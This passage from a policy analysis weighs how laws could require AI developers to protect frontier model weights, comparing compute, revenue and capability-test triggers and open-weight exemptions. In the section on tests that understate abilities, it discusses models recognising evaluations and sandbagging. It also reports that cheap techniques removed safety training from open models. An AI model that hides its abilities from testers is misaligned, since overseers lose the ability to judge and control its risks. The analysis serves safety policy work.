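The bill does not separately define "control" or "gross revenues", so it is unclear whether a cloud company controls a start-up if it owns 40% of it and supplies most of its chips. If it does not, the start-up counts as a small independent business. A private company in the large tier would have to disclose everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The start-up would not be in that tier, so the government might not learn who its major owners are.

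### Foreign and state-funded developers

The FRONTIER Act applies to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", regardless of nationality. It therefore appears to cover a Chinese or French developer that sells access to a model above 10^26 in the United States. Such a developer's accounts would be harder to check than an American company's, and a fine would be harder to collect if the developer had no American assets.

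An American mandate would also have limited effect abroad, because a government may be able to obtain weights by ordering a company on its territory to hand them over, and even SL5 defences would not prevent that. For a foreign developer, an American law would do more good by protecting any copies of its models' weights on servers in the United States.

Revenue and spending are poor measures of a state-funded laboratory's size. A government can give a laboratory chips, electricity and staff without asking for a product in return. The laboratory would then have no sales and might have "paid or incurred" very little, to use the bill's wording for AI spending. It could train a model with 2×10^26 operations and still be in the lowest tier.

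Counting donated computing at its market price would help, but not enough on its own. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, a final run of 2×10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, so the laboratory would reach $1 billion only if the law also put a value on its experiments, failed runs and staff. Compute is the better test here because the number of operations is the same whoever pays for them.

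### Others who hold a copy

All of these laws define a developer as whoever trained the model, so holding a copy of the weights does not make a cloud company or customer a frontier developer.

Suppose B rents servers from A and keeps its weights there. Under the FRONTIER Act, A is a very large frontier developer and one of the most heavily regulated companies in the industry, but its framework has to cover only its own models. B is not large, so it needs no framework. The bill would therefore not require anyone to plan for the security of B's weights.

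If B ran out of money and sold its weights to a company that had never trained a large model, the buyer would not become a frontier developer just by holding them. It might become one by training the model further, depending on how regulators interpret the rule that counts earlier training towards the total.

A mandate that passed the duty on to everyone who holds a private copy would solve most of this. It could also bar the developer from sending weights to anyone who can't meet the required level. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act already makes a subcontractor that does part of an outside verifier's work take on the verifier's obligations for that part, including confidentiality.

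The verifiers are a risk because a very large developer has to give them timely access to its systems. The bill lets the developer impose security rules on them only if the rules are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill also lists cybersecurity and national security as grounds for such rules, and it lets the developer require auditors to work on its premises and copy nothing. The verifiers should probably face the same restrictions. Unpublished weights are surely a trade secret, but a developer should not have to rely on that argument to stop a verifier from taking a copy.

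Government agencies can also hold model weights. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act provides for an agency to receive them, and an agency that collected copies from several developers would be a more attractive target than any one developer. Tests based on revenue or AI spending make no sense for an agency, so Congress would have to name the agency in the law, set the security level its systems must reach, and fund those systems before the first copy arrived.

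The SAFE AI Act, a rival to the FRONTIER Act, would reduce the need for such copies. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. The evaluators would need vetting like other insiders, but the weights could stay where they are.

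## Measured capabilities as the test

A capability test measures what a model can do, so it could cover the small company C, whose model is strong at cyberattack, without covering the harmless retailer E. Testers give a model dangerous tasks under controlled conditions, and the results determine how well the developer has to protect the model's weights.

### From a dangerous ability to a security level

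To build such a test, a regulator first names an ability that would do serious harm if a thief had the model. The description has to be specific enough to test, such as "can break into a well-defended company network without expert help" rather than "good at hacking".

The regulator then chooses evaluations, which are sets of tasks that stand in for real attacks. For hacking, these can be practice networks with realistic defences. For biological weapons, testers can't let anyone make an actual pathogen, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as questions about laboratory problems, or trials that compare beginners who have the model's help with beginners who don't. The regulator then sets the score at which the law treats the ability as present, and assigns a security level to that score.

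Suppose a regulator builds 50 practice networks and requires SL3, RAND's security level for defending against criminal syndicates and insiders, for any model that breaks into at least 20 of them. C's model breaks into 18, so C doesn't have to meet SL3. But a score of 18 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate of about 24% to 50%, so the model's true rate may well be above the regulator's 40% threshold. With 500 networks and the same success rate, the range would shrink to about 32% to 40%, but the test would cost much more. The threshold is also partly arbitrary, because the harm a thief would do with a model can't be calculated from the number of practice networks it breaks into.

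The regulator also has to decide which version of the model to test. C's product may refuse to attack anything, but a thief can train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200. A test for a security mandate should therefore use a version without refusals, even if a test for a law on product releases would not.

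### What the companies' own frameworks require

Several AI companies already apply capability tests to themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared a dozen company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that their shared elements include capability thresholds and protection of model weights. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

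The table shows which abilities trigger stronger protection at three companies. The rows for Anthropic follow the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the rows for OpenAI follow its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and the rows for Google follow the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

| Company | Ability | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3, Anthropic's own standard |
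| Anthropic | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3; about SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Anthropic | Automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Research into much stronger security; about SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | "High", for example helping novices to make known biological or chemical threats | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
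| OpenAI | "Critical", for example helping experts to create highly dangerous new threats | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google | Substantial help with severe cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction | About SL2 |
| Google | Substantially speeds up AI development | About SL3 |
| Google | Fully automates the work of AI research teams | About SL4 |

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described ASL-3 as protection against weight theft by non-state attackers. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. Google recommended only SL2 for models that give similar help with weapons, so companies that agree on which abilities are dangerous still disagree about how much security those abilities require. A government would have to settle that disagreement before copying these frameworks into law.

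All three companies published new documents in 2026. According to Future AGI (2026), a software vendor, the April revision of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "Tracked Capability Levels", which give an earlier signal than the main thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a separate chapter on security.

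Anthropic's revision of its safety policy matters most for a security law. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and SL4 is now only an industry recommendation. Anthropic's reason is that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

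That reason shows that a developer can set aside a voluntary capability test when the protection it requires becomes expensive. It doesn't count against a mandate, because a law would bind Anthropic's American competitors too.

The July policy also leaves the middle steps of the test open. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in highly specific detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument that the model is safe, and accepts that people may judge such arguments very differently. One way to meet its threshold for automated research is for the pace of AI progress as a whole to double, which isn't a property of any single model. A company can work with a threshold defined this way, but a court would have trouble deciding whether a developer had crossed it.

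### What the test gets right

The capability test comes closest to measuring what a thief could do with a stolen model. A single figure for size can't measure this, as CAISI's uneven results for DeepSeek's V4-Pro in science and hacking showed.

With a better sample of practice networks, C would probably have to protect its model because of the model's hacking score, however little compute it used. E could run a few cheap tests and be exempt. B, the start-up, would get no special treatment for having no revenue. The regulator could also match the protection to the ability, requiring SL3 for a model that would mainly help criminals and SL4 for one that an intelligence service would want. It could also take account of what anyone can already download.

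Better training methods wouldn't make a threshold based on measured capabilities obsolete. A model that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous whether it took 10^27 operations to train or 10^24. The regulator would still have to update the test tasks as real defences improve, but that is easier than guessing how fast algorithms will advance.

### The weights exist before anyone can test them

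A model can be evaluated only once it exists, and by then a thief can copy it. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

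Keeping the methods secret helps only as long as the weights are secure, because a thief with a copy of either model could use it to look for the same weaknesses. The companies discovered the ability in models that already existed, so a security duty triggered by that discovery would have started too late. Hashim and colleagues report that the disclosures led the National Security Agency to urge "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards.

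According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day the company began a limited release. Using a model is less serious than copying its weights, but the incident shows that a developer may have little time between learning what a model can do and having to protect it from outsiders.

**Safety margins** are one remedy. The regulator sets the passing level below the dangerous ability, so that a developer crosses it before its model becomes dangerous. Early versions of Anthropic's policy set the level so that a model below it should still be safe after a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods.

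The notice a margin gives depends on how fast effective compute grows. If training runs grow *g*-fold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability *r*-fold a year, a margin of *m* lasts

log(*m*) / log(*g* × *r*) years

If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold a year, a margin of six lasts just under nine months. If methods improve twentyfold a year, it lasts about five months. If an SL4 site takes two years to build, the margin has to be 144 in the slow case and 6,400 in the fast one. A model that far below the danger level is weak, so many harmless developers would have to start building SL4 sites.

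The margin of six was also hard to use. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish the margin, because its techniques couldn't predict abilities that far ahead with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Evaluation during training can catch some unexpected capabilities before the run ends. Developers save copies of a model as it learns, and they can test each one. In a 75-day run with a test every ten days, the developer might find on day 40 that the model has crossed a warning level. It could then restrict staff access, move the saved copies offline or stop the run, but the remaining 35 days would be too little time to build a secure facility. Later reinforcement learning may add abilities that the saved copies lacked, so the developer has to test again at the end.

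**Forecasts** are the only remedy here that could give years of notice, and Anthropic has already used one. On 10 November 2026, it stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this finding on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on current models, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

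A law could allow the same kind of early finding. This would give developers time to build an SL4 site, but the finding would be much harder to check than a test score. A developer that didn't want to build the site could forecast slower progress, so a regulator would need its own forecast, perhaps based on smaller models from the same developer.

If the defences still aren't ready, the developer can wait. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Anthropic was delaying training by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the delay could grow if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Six weeks is enough to fix software and tighten procedures. Construction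 for SL5 takes years, so a rule that made developers wait would amount to a long ban on training for anyone who hadn't started early. Only the law could make all domestic competitors wait together, but foreign developers would continue.

### Tests that understate what a model can do

A model that completes a dangerous task in testing has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may have succeeded with better testing methods. Anthropic's 2024 review found that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but testers usually have only weeks to work with a model, while someone who steals it can keep improving it for years.

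Evaluations can also omit the ability that turns out to matter. A hacking test made of practice networks measures break-ins, so a model that finds flaws in the mathematics of encryption could get only a modest score.

A model might also recognise the test and behave differently. It might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or put in less effort. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. In its scaling policy, the company also expects models to become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

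Better testing reduces the problem. Testers can train the model directly on the dangerous task, which tends to bring out an ability it would otherwise not show, and they can make the test look more like ordinary work. Access to the weights helps with both. Tests done with that access are also more relevant to a security mandate, because someone who stole the weights would have the same access. But each outside tester with access to the weights is another person who could leak them.

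It is getting harder to show that a model lacks an ability. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Instead of relying only on the threshold, Anthropic decided to write reports on the risk of sabotage for all later models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

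A law could treat doubt the same way, by presuming that a model near the threshold has the ability until its developer shows otherwise. Toh and Jain suggest a similar rule for access to AI, which would provisionally place a system in the next tier up until its developer supplies the missing evidence. The presumption would have little effect on E, because its model would fail even easy versions of the tests. It would burden developers whose models are close to the threshold, and some of them would build expensive defences for models that didn't need them.

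### Who runs the test

If crossing a threshold would cost a developer $1 billion, a developer that runs its own test has a strong financial incentive to accept a low score. It can get one without cheating, by stopping after the first reasonable attempt to bring out an ability or by choosing slightly harder tasks.

A developer can also change the protection its own standard requires. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since insiders with wide access are very hard to stop. But a law that let companies adjust their own standards just before those standards applied would still provide almost no protection.

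Outsiders have trouble checking such decisions. Brundage (2026) finds that they lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises at least one full outside review when a risk report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they publish their comments. But Anthropic decides whether the two conditions apply, and its chief executive and one other officer make the final judgement about risk.

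Toh and Jain describe three ways to assign models to tiers:

- Developers can do it themselves, which is fast but has no independent check.
- Regulators can write thresholds into law, which gives them authority but is slow and coarse.
- An independent body can certify the result against published tests, which is the option Toh and Jain prefer.

Support for outside testing is now broad. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called for mandatory, independent audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. They also report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations, while the SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators.

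Government testing seems feasible for the largest companies. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated reading of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) argues that because there are roughly five frontier laboratories, the government could assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. The government would still need skilled staff, up-to-date methods and access to the models. Khan points out that there are no agreed ways yet to measure even hacking and weapons ability, and that OpenAI would have the government develop them with the companies being measured.

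A deadline can undermine a testing requirement. Under OpenAI's proposal, Khan writes, testing before release would be mandatory, but a developer could release its model if the government didn't finish in time. A security mandate should instead require the higher level of protection until the tests are complete. That gives developers a reason to cooperate, though it also lets an understaffed agency impose large costs on them through delay.

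### Finding C in the first place

This assumes that somebody has decided to test the model. Five large laboratories are easy to find, but C is one of many small companies that train or modify models. Anthropic's policy recommends that rules on who must provide a risk analysis spare smaller developers unnecessary work. This is sensible for most of them, but it would leave C unexamined.

Testing every company lightly may be affordable. If an automated screening test cost $100,000 and there were 1,000 models worth screening, the total would be $100 million, a tenth of the invented price of SL4 for one company. Most models would score too low to need further attention. Small companies would find the test a nuisance, especially if they had to repeat it after every change to a model. C could also still fail to submit the best version of its model.

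The government can also test products without asking for the weights. C sells access to its model, so an agency could buy access and test how well the model attacks a practice network. Refusals would hide some of the model's ability, and the agency would learn nothing about models that C hadn't released. Reports from employees, security researchers and customers would fill some of these gaps. A regulator could instead use compute to decide whom to test, but that would miss C, which falls below the usual thresholds.

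### A hazard scale set by government

Some proposals let officials judge which models are dangerous instead of putting a fixed test in the statute. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which names no author, would have federal agencies and national laboratories draw up a scale of AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The agencies would check the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners based inside the leading companies would then test whether each model's safeguards matched its risk and protected it from theft.

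The proposal is based on the hazard categories for American nuclear sites and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Both comparisons support tying protection to danger, but they are less helpful on measurement. A nuclear site's hazard category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which its operator knows in advance, but a developer can't measure a model's hacking ability before training it. The biosafety comparison is somewhat closer, because a laboratory can treat an unidentified sample as dangerous until it knows more, and a regulator could do the same with a new model.

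Six months is very little time to agree on a scale when evaluation methods are missing. Khan compares the problem to one in cybersecurity, where Congress passed an incident-reporting law in 2022 but the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later. The proposal places examiners only at companies developing the most advanced models, so it would need another way to find C.

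### Designation by an official

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Moran, 2026), a House bill from June, gives more power to a single official. Within 180 days, the Secretary of Commerce would issue regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the developers and models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A designated developer would have seven days to report a theft of weights, a credible attempt at one, or the discovery of dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and weapons. The bill does not require any level of protection. Fines could reach $2 million for each day a violation continues.

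The wording is broad enough to cover C, since it has no minimum for compute or revenue. It also covers a company that fine-tunes another company's model until the model meets a threshold. But the duty to report dangerous abilities applies only to developers the Secretary has already designated, so C wouldn't have to report that its model was good at hacking until the Secretary had learned about it some other way.

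The bill would need further changes before it could support a security mandate. It bars governments from using the reports to regulate the developer that sent them, except to respond to risks to national security or public safety. That encourages honest reporting, but it leaves unclear whether the Secretary could use a report of a dangerous ability to require SL4. The bill also has no procedure of its own for a developer to contest a designation or have it lifted once its model is no longer dangerous. The lack of a procedure matters much more for a security mandate costing $1 billion than for a duty to send reports.

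The government has already acted against particular models without such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which lets the government tell one company that a particular product needs an export licence without first issuing a general rule. According to Mills, the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models, came after researchers bypassed their safety guardrails, and was the first use of American export controls directly on model weights. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to withdraw the models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July.

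The letter shows that an official can reach a decision about two named models faster than a compute threshold or a set of agreed evaluations could have produced one. But the letter controlled who could receive the models and did not require Anthropic to guard its own copies any better. The reported reason, weak guardrails, is also a poor basis for a security mandate, because weak guardrails make a model riskier to offer to customers but hardly change what a thief can do with the weights.

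It also shows how hard such decisions are to predict. Ten days before the withdrawal, an executive order had set up a voluntary framework and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House then decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. Developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating similar models alike. An official with this much freedom could punish a company for its politics or spare a favoured one.

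The opposite danger is that the companies capture the regulator. Khan observes that an agency free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which here is usually a leading developer. Khan proposes using the ordinary procedure for binding American rules, which requires public notice, a comment period and a stated reason for each change. This is slower than issuing a letter, but it lets a small company object to a threshold that its larger competitors helped to write.

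How much discretion an official should have depends on what the order requires. Restricting access to a model or moving its weights offline takes days, and a developer can reverse it if the official was wrong, so a temporary emergency power carries limited risk. But for SL4 and SL5, a developer has to begin construction long before the official could know what the finished model can do, so published criteria matter more than a fast decision. The SAFE AI Act already makes roughly this division. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

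## Models whose weights are published

How much a thief gains from stealing a model depends on what the thief could have downloaded for free. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are now good enough that many closed models would give a thief little or nothing extra. The EU and the United States have both written exemptions for closed models for this reason, although the American exemption never took full effect.

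### The argument for an exemption

The argument is that theft does harm by giving the thief an ability the thief lacked before. A thief gains no new ability by stealing a model if one at least as capable can already be downloaded. Protecting the model from theft then prevents no harm, so everything its developer spends on reaching SL4 is over-coverage.

A security law has little reason to make developers guard weights that are already public, because guarding one copy doesn't stop anyone from downloading another. A closed model may still need protection even if the best open model is ahead of it in most fields, because the closed model may be better in the field a thief cares about.

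The first premise also leaves out some reasons for stealing a model. A thief with a copy of retailer E's model could work out in private which messages trick it into granting refunds, then use them on E's customer service. A better open model wouldn't help, because the thief needs the model that E runs. E would bear most of that loss, though, so it has good reason to prevent it without a mandate.

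### Different strengths in different fields

CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) released in June 2026. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, but its hacking abilities were closer to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. A closed model released in January 2026 could therefore be ahead of GLM-5.2 overall but behind it at hacking.

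The result also depends on the kind of test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks.

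*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public data, and by eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private ones are probably a better guide for an exemption.

The invented scores below show what can go wrong for C, the small company whose model is strong at cyberattack.

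| Test | C's model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 80 | 60 |
| Biology | 30 | 70 |
| AI research | 25 | 65 |
| Average | 45 | 65 |

A rule that compared averages would exempt C, even though criminals who stole C's model would get a better hacking tool than any they could download. The exemption should apply only if the open model is at least as good as the developer's model in every dangerous field.

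Requiring a single open model that matches the closed model in every field is also safer than accepting a different open model for each field. A closed model that is good at both biology and long unsupervised work might finish a project that neither of two open models that are each good at only one could manage.

### Safeguards, methods and tampering

A developer often holds versions of its model that it never offers to customers, including some not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Stealing one of these saves a thief very little work if an equally capable open model exists, because the thief can remove the open model's safeguards instead. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread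 of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

An unreleased version is a bigger concern if it contains knowledge the published one lacks. Suppose the open-weight developer D removes dangerous biology from the training data of the model it publishes, but keeps a private version trained on the full data. A thief could not get the missing knowledge by stripping the safeguards from the public version. The law should therefore compare each version separately and keep protecting the private one.

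A thief inside a developer's network may find research secrets as well as weights. A small model that the developer trained to test a new method may be worse than several open ones, but the method could still be valuable to a rival state. A law that exempts the model's weights should still require the developer to protect its research secrets.

Publishing a model's weights, however, makes tampering more harmful. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that users can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, all of which carry the original's behaviour. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese open models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. Someone who planted a hidden flaw in such a model before its release could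 affect every company that used it, and the developer could not recall the copies.

A developer can protect against some tampering with little effort by publishing a digital fingerprint of the weights file, which lets users check that their download matches the original. A fingerprint doesn't help if someone altered the weights before the developer created it. To prevent that, the developer needs controls on who can change the weights and the training data. These controls should apply to any model that its developer plans to publish, even if better open models exist.

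### Commitment 6 of the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's exemption is in a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Regulators presume that a developer following the Code complies with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Meta declined to sign, and none of the large Chinese open-weight developers appears on the Commission's list of signatories.

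Under Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories protect their models against theft and unauthorised release. They choose which attackers to defend against, but the list must include insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. The required measures include encryption, a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, and background checks on staff who could access those weights.

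The duty ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one downloadable model.

| Case | Treatment under Commitment 6 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer plans to publish the weights but has not yet done so | The duty applies until publication, unless a better open model exists | Protection at SL4 would be expensive for such a short period |
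| The developer has published the weights | The duty has ended | Users still depend on an official copy that nobody has altered |
| The weights are closed and the model is weaker than the best open one | Exempt | "Inferior" has no definition |

Under the first row, a promise to publish the weights rightly makes no difference. The developer can change its plans, and a thief who steals the weights early gets them before anyone has prepared for their release.

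The second row leaves some doubt about whether the duty still covers versions that the developer keeps private. Comparisons between models apply to a single version under the Code's glossary, so a private version with extra abilities should not qualify as inferior just because the public one does. But the provision that ends the duty at publication is not a comparison, and a developer might argue that publishing one version ends the duty for all of them. A statute should state explicitly that publishing one version does not end the duty for private ones.

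The exemption in the third row depends on the meaning of "inferior". C's model in the invented table is exempt if the word means inferior on average, but C has to protect the model if it means inferior in every relevant field. The second reading better fits the Code's purpose of controlling particular risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons. The exemption is also too broad for a model that its developer is about to publish, because it covers all of Commitment 6, including the measures against insiders and the check of training data for tampering.

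The exemption reduces over-coverage. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the duties for the most advanced models, and they warned that the EU's compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. As open models improve, Commitment 6 exempts the weaker closed models above that threshold from the security duty without a change to the threshold.

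### The American export rule of January 2025

The United States tried a similar exemption based on compute. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, added export controls on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". According to a legal summary in the National Law Review, sending such weights to any country would have required a licence. The bureau would normally have granted one for a list of favoured countries and refused it for the rest.

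Published weights were exempt because American export controls don't apply to published software and technology, not because officials had judged the weights harmless.

The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The threshold started at 10^26 operations and would have risen whenever somebody published a model above it. Developers could classify their own models or ask the bureau to decide.

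Operations are easier to compare than capabilities, but a model that took more operations to train isn't always more capable. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's closed Grok 4 took 5×10^26 operations to train, and that the open Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10^24. On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and Grok 4 scored 147, a difference within the margins of error. With Kimi K2.5 as the most advanced published model, the export rule would have kept controlling Grok 4, which took 86 times as much compute to train but was no more capable.

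The opposite mistake would be more dangerous. If xAI had published Grok 4's weights, the line would have risen from 10^26 to 5×10^26 operations. The rule would then have exempted any closed model between the two, such as start-up B's model at 2×10^26, even if it was far more capable than Grok 4.

The rule treated improved versions of open models differently. A company that trained an open model further needed a licence to export the result only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5×10^25 operations and a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open model. If D's model, at 2×10^26, were the most advanced, the limit would be 5×10^25. A company could use 2×10^25 operations to make a private copy of D's model much better at hacking, and the rule would treat the copy as public. A security mandate should treat it as a new closed model and require its abilities to be compared with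 those of models anyone can download.

Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but the Commerce Department withdrew it that month. The rule therefore provides no evidence of how a threshold tied to open models works in practice.

### How long a closed model stays ahead

The time open models take to catch up determines how long a closed model needs protection under the exemption. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several measurements of this lag, and AISI's study provides another.

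| Date | Measured by | Field | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. The lag AISI measured for hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since shrunk, while the general lag Epoch AI measured grew slightly. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

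Fasano and colleagues found GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in), about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI found implies that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from slightly before Mythos Preview. The two results are close, but Epoch AI's is more independent, because the other is Anthropic's comparison of a competitor's model with its own.

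These lags run from one model's release to another's, but a closed model's weights exist before its release. If a developer trains a model for 75 days, tests it for three months and then keeps its lead for six, the weights need protection for just under a year. Protection should also last until open models catch up in the field where they are slowest. If they match a closed model at hacking six months after its release and at biology after ten, its weights should stay protected for ten months after release.

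A leading developer keeps replacing its best model. If it releases a new one every three months and open models trail by six, about two of its released models are ahead of the open ones at any time, along with whatever it is training or testing. The developer therefore needs a secure facility permanently, even though a single model's lead of less than a year couldn't justify one that takes several years to build. The facility only has to hold a few models at a time.

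The exemption matters more for developers behind the leaders. If open models trail the best closed ones by six months, a company eight months behind would not need SL4, however much compute it used, because a thief could download an open model at least as capable. The exception is a company whose model is unusually good in one field. The exemption could therefore spare many developers above a compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 from an SL4 mandate.

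### How Chinese releases move the exemption

The best open models have recently come from Chinese companies. CAISI judged in July that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open model for hacking when it came out, though well behind the strongest closed American models. CAISI then found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better at developing exploits. By September, GLM-5.3 had taken the lead. An American exemption tied to the best open model would have changed three times in one summer because of decisions made in China.

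The House Homeland Security Committee's report of 20 November 2026 describes these releases as a deliberate strategy. According to the report, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and cheap computing help the developers bear heavy losses. The report concludes, mainly from Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, that it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Epoch AI later measured a lag of six to seven months, which suggests that the old assumption was still roughly right for hacking, but a lag that short is not very reassuring.

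Suppose an American company has a closed model slightly weaker than GLM-5.3 in every dangerous field and is halfway through building an SL4 site for it. When Zhipu publishes GLM-5.3's weights, the duty to protect the American model ends. The company may still want the site for its next model, but it can't predict when a foreign competitor's release will change its obligations again. The exemption could also stop expanding if Beijing restricts foreign access to China's most advanced models, which it has reportedly considered.

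The exemption has to reflect what thieves can obtain, even though it may seem wrong to let a foreign company decide what an American law covers, especially one under American trade restrictions, as Zhipu is. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop a criminal group from downloading one, so such a ban should not affect the exemption.

A foreign government could, in theory, have a model published in order to weaken the protection of American ones. It would gain nothing if the published model were at least as good in every dangerous field, because its spies would have no reason to steal the American models that became exempt. The tactic could work if the law compared average scores across fields, since a closed model with one outstanding skill would lose its protection. A sensible safeguard is to start the exemption only after a government tester has compared the models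 field by field. This need not take long. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, within weeks of the model's release.

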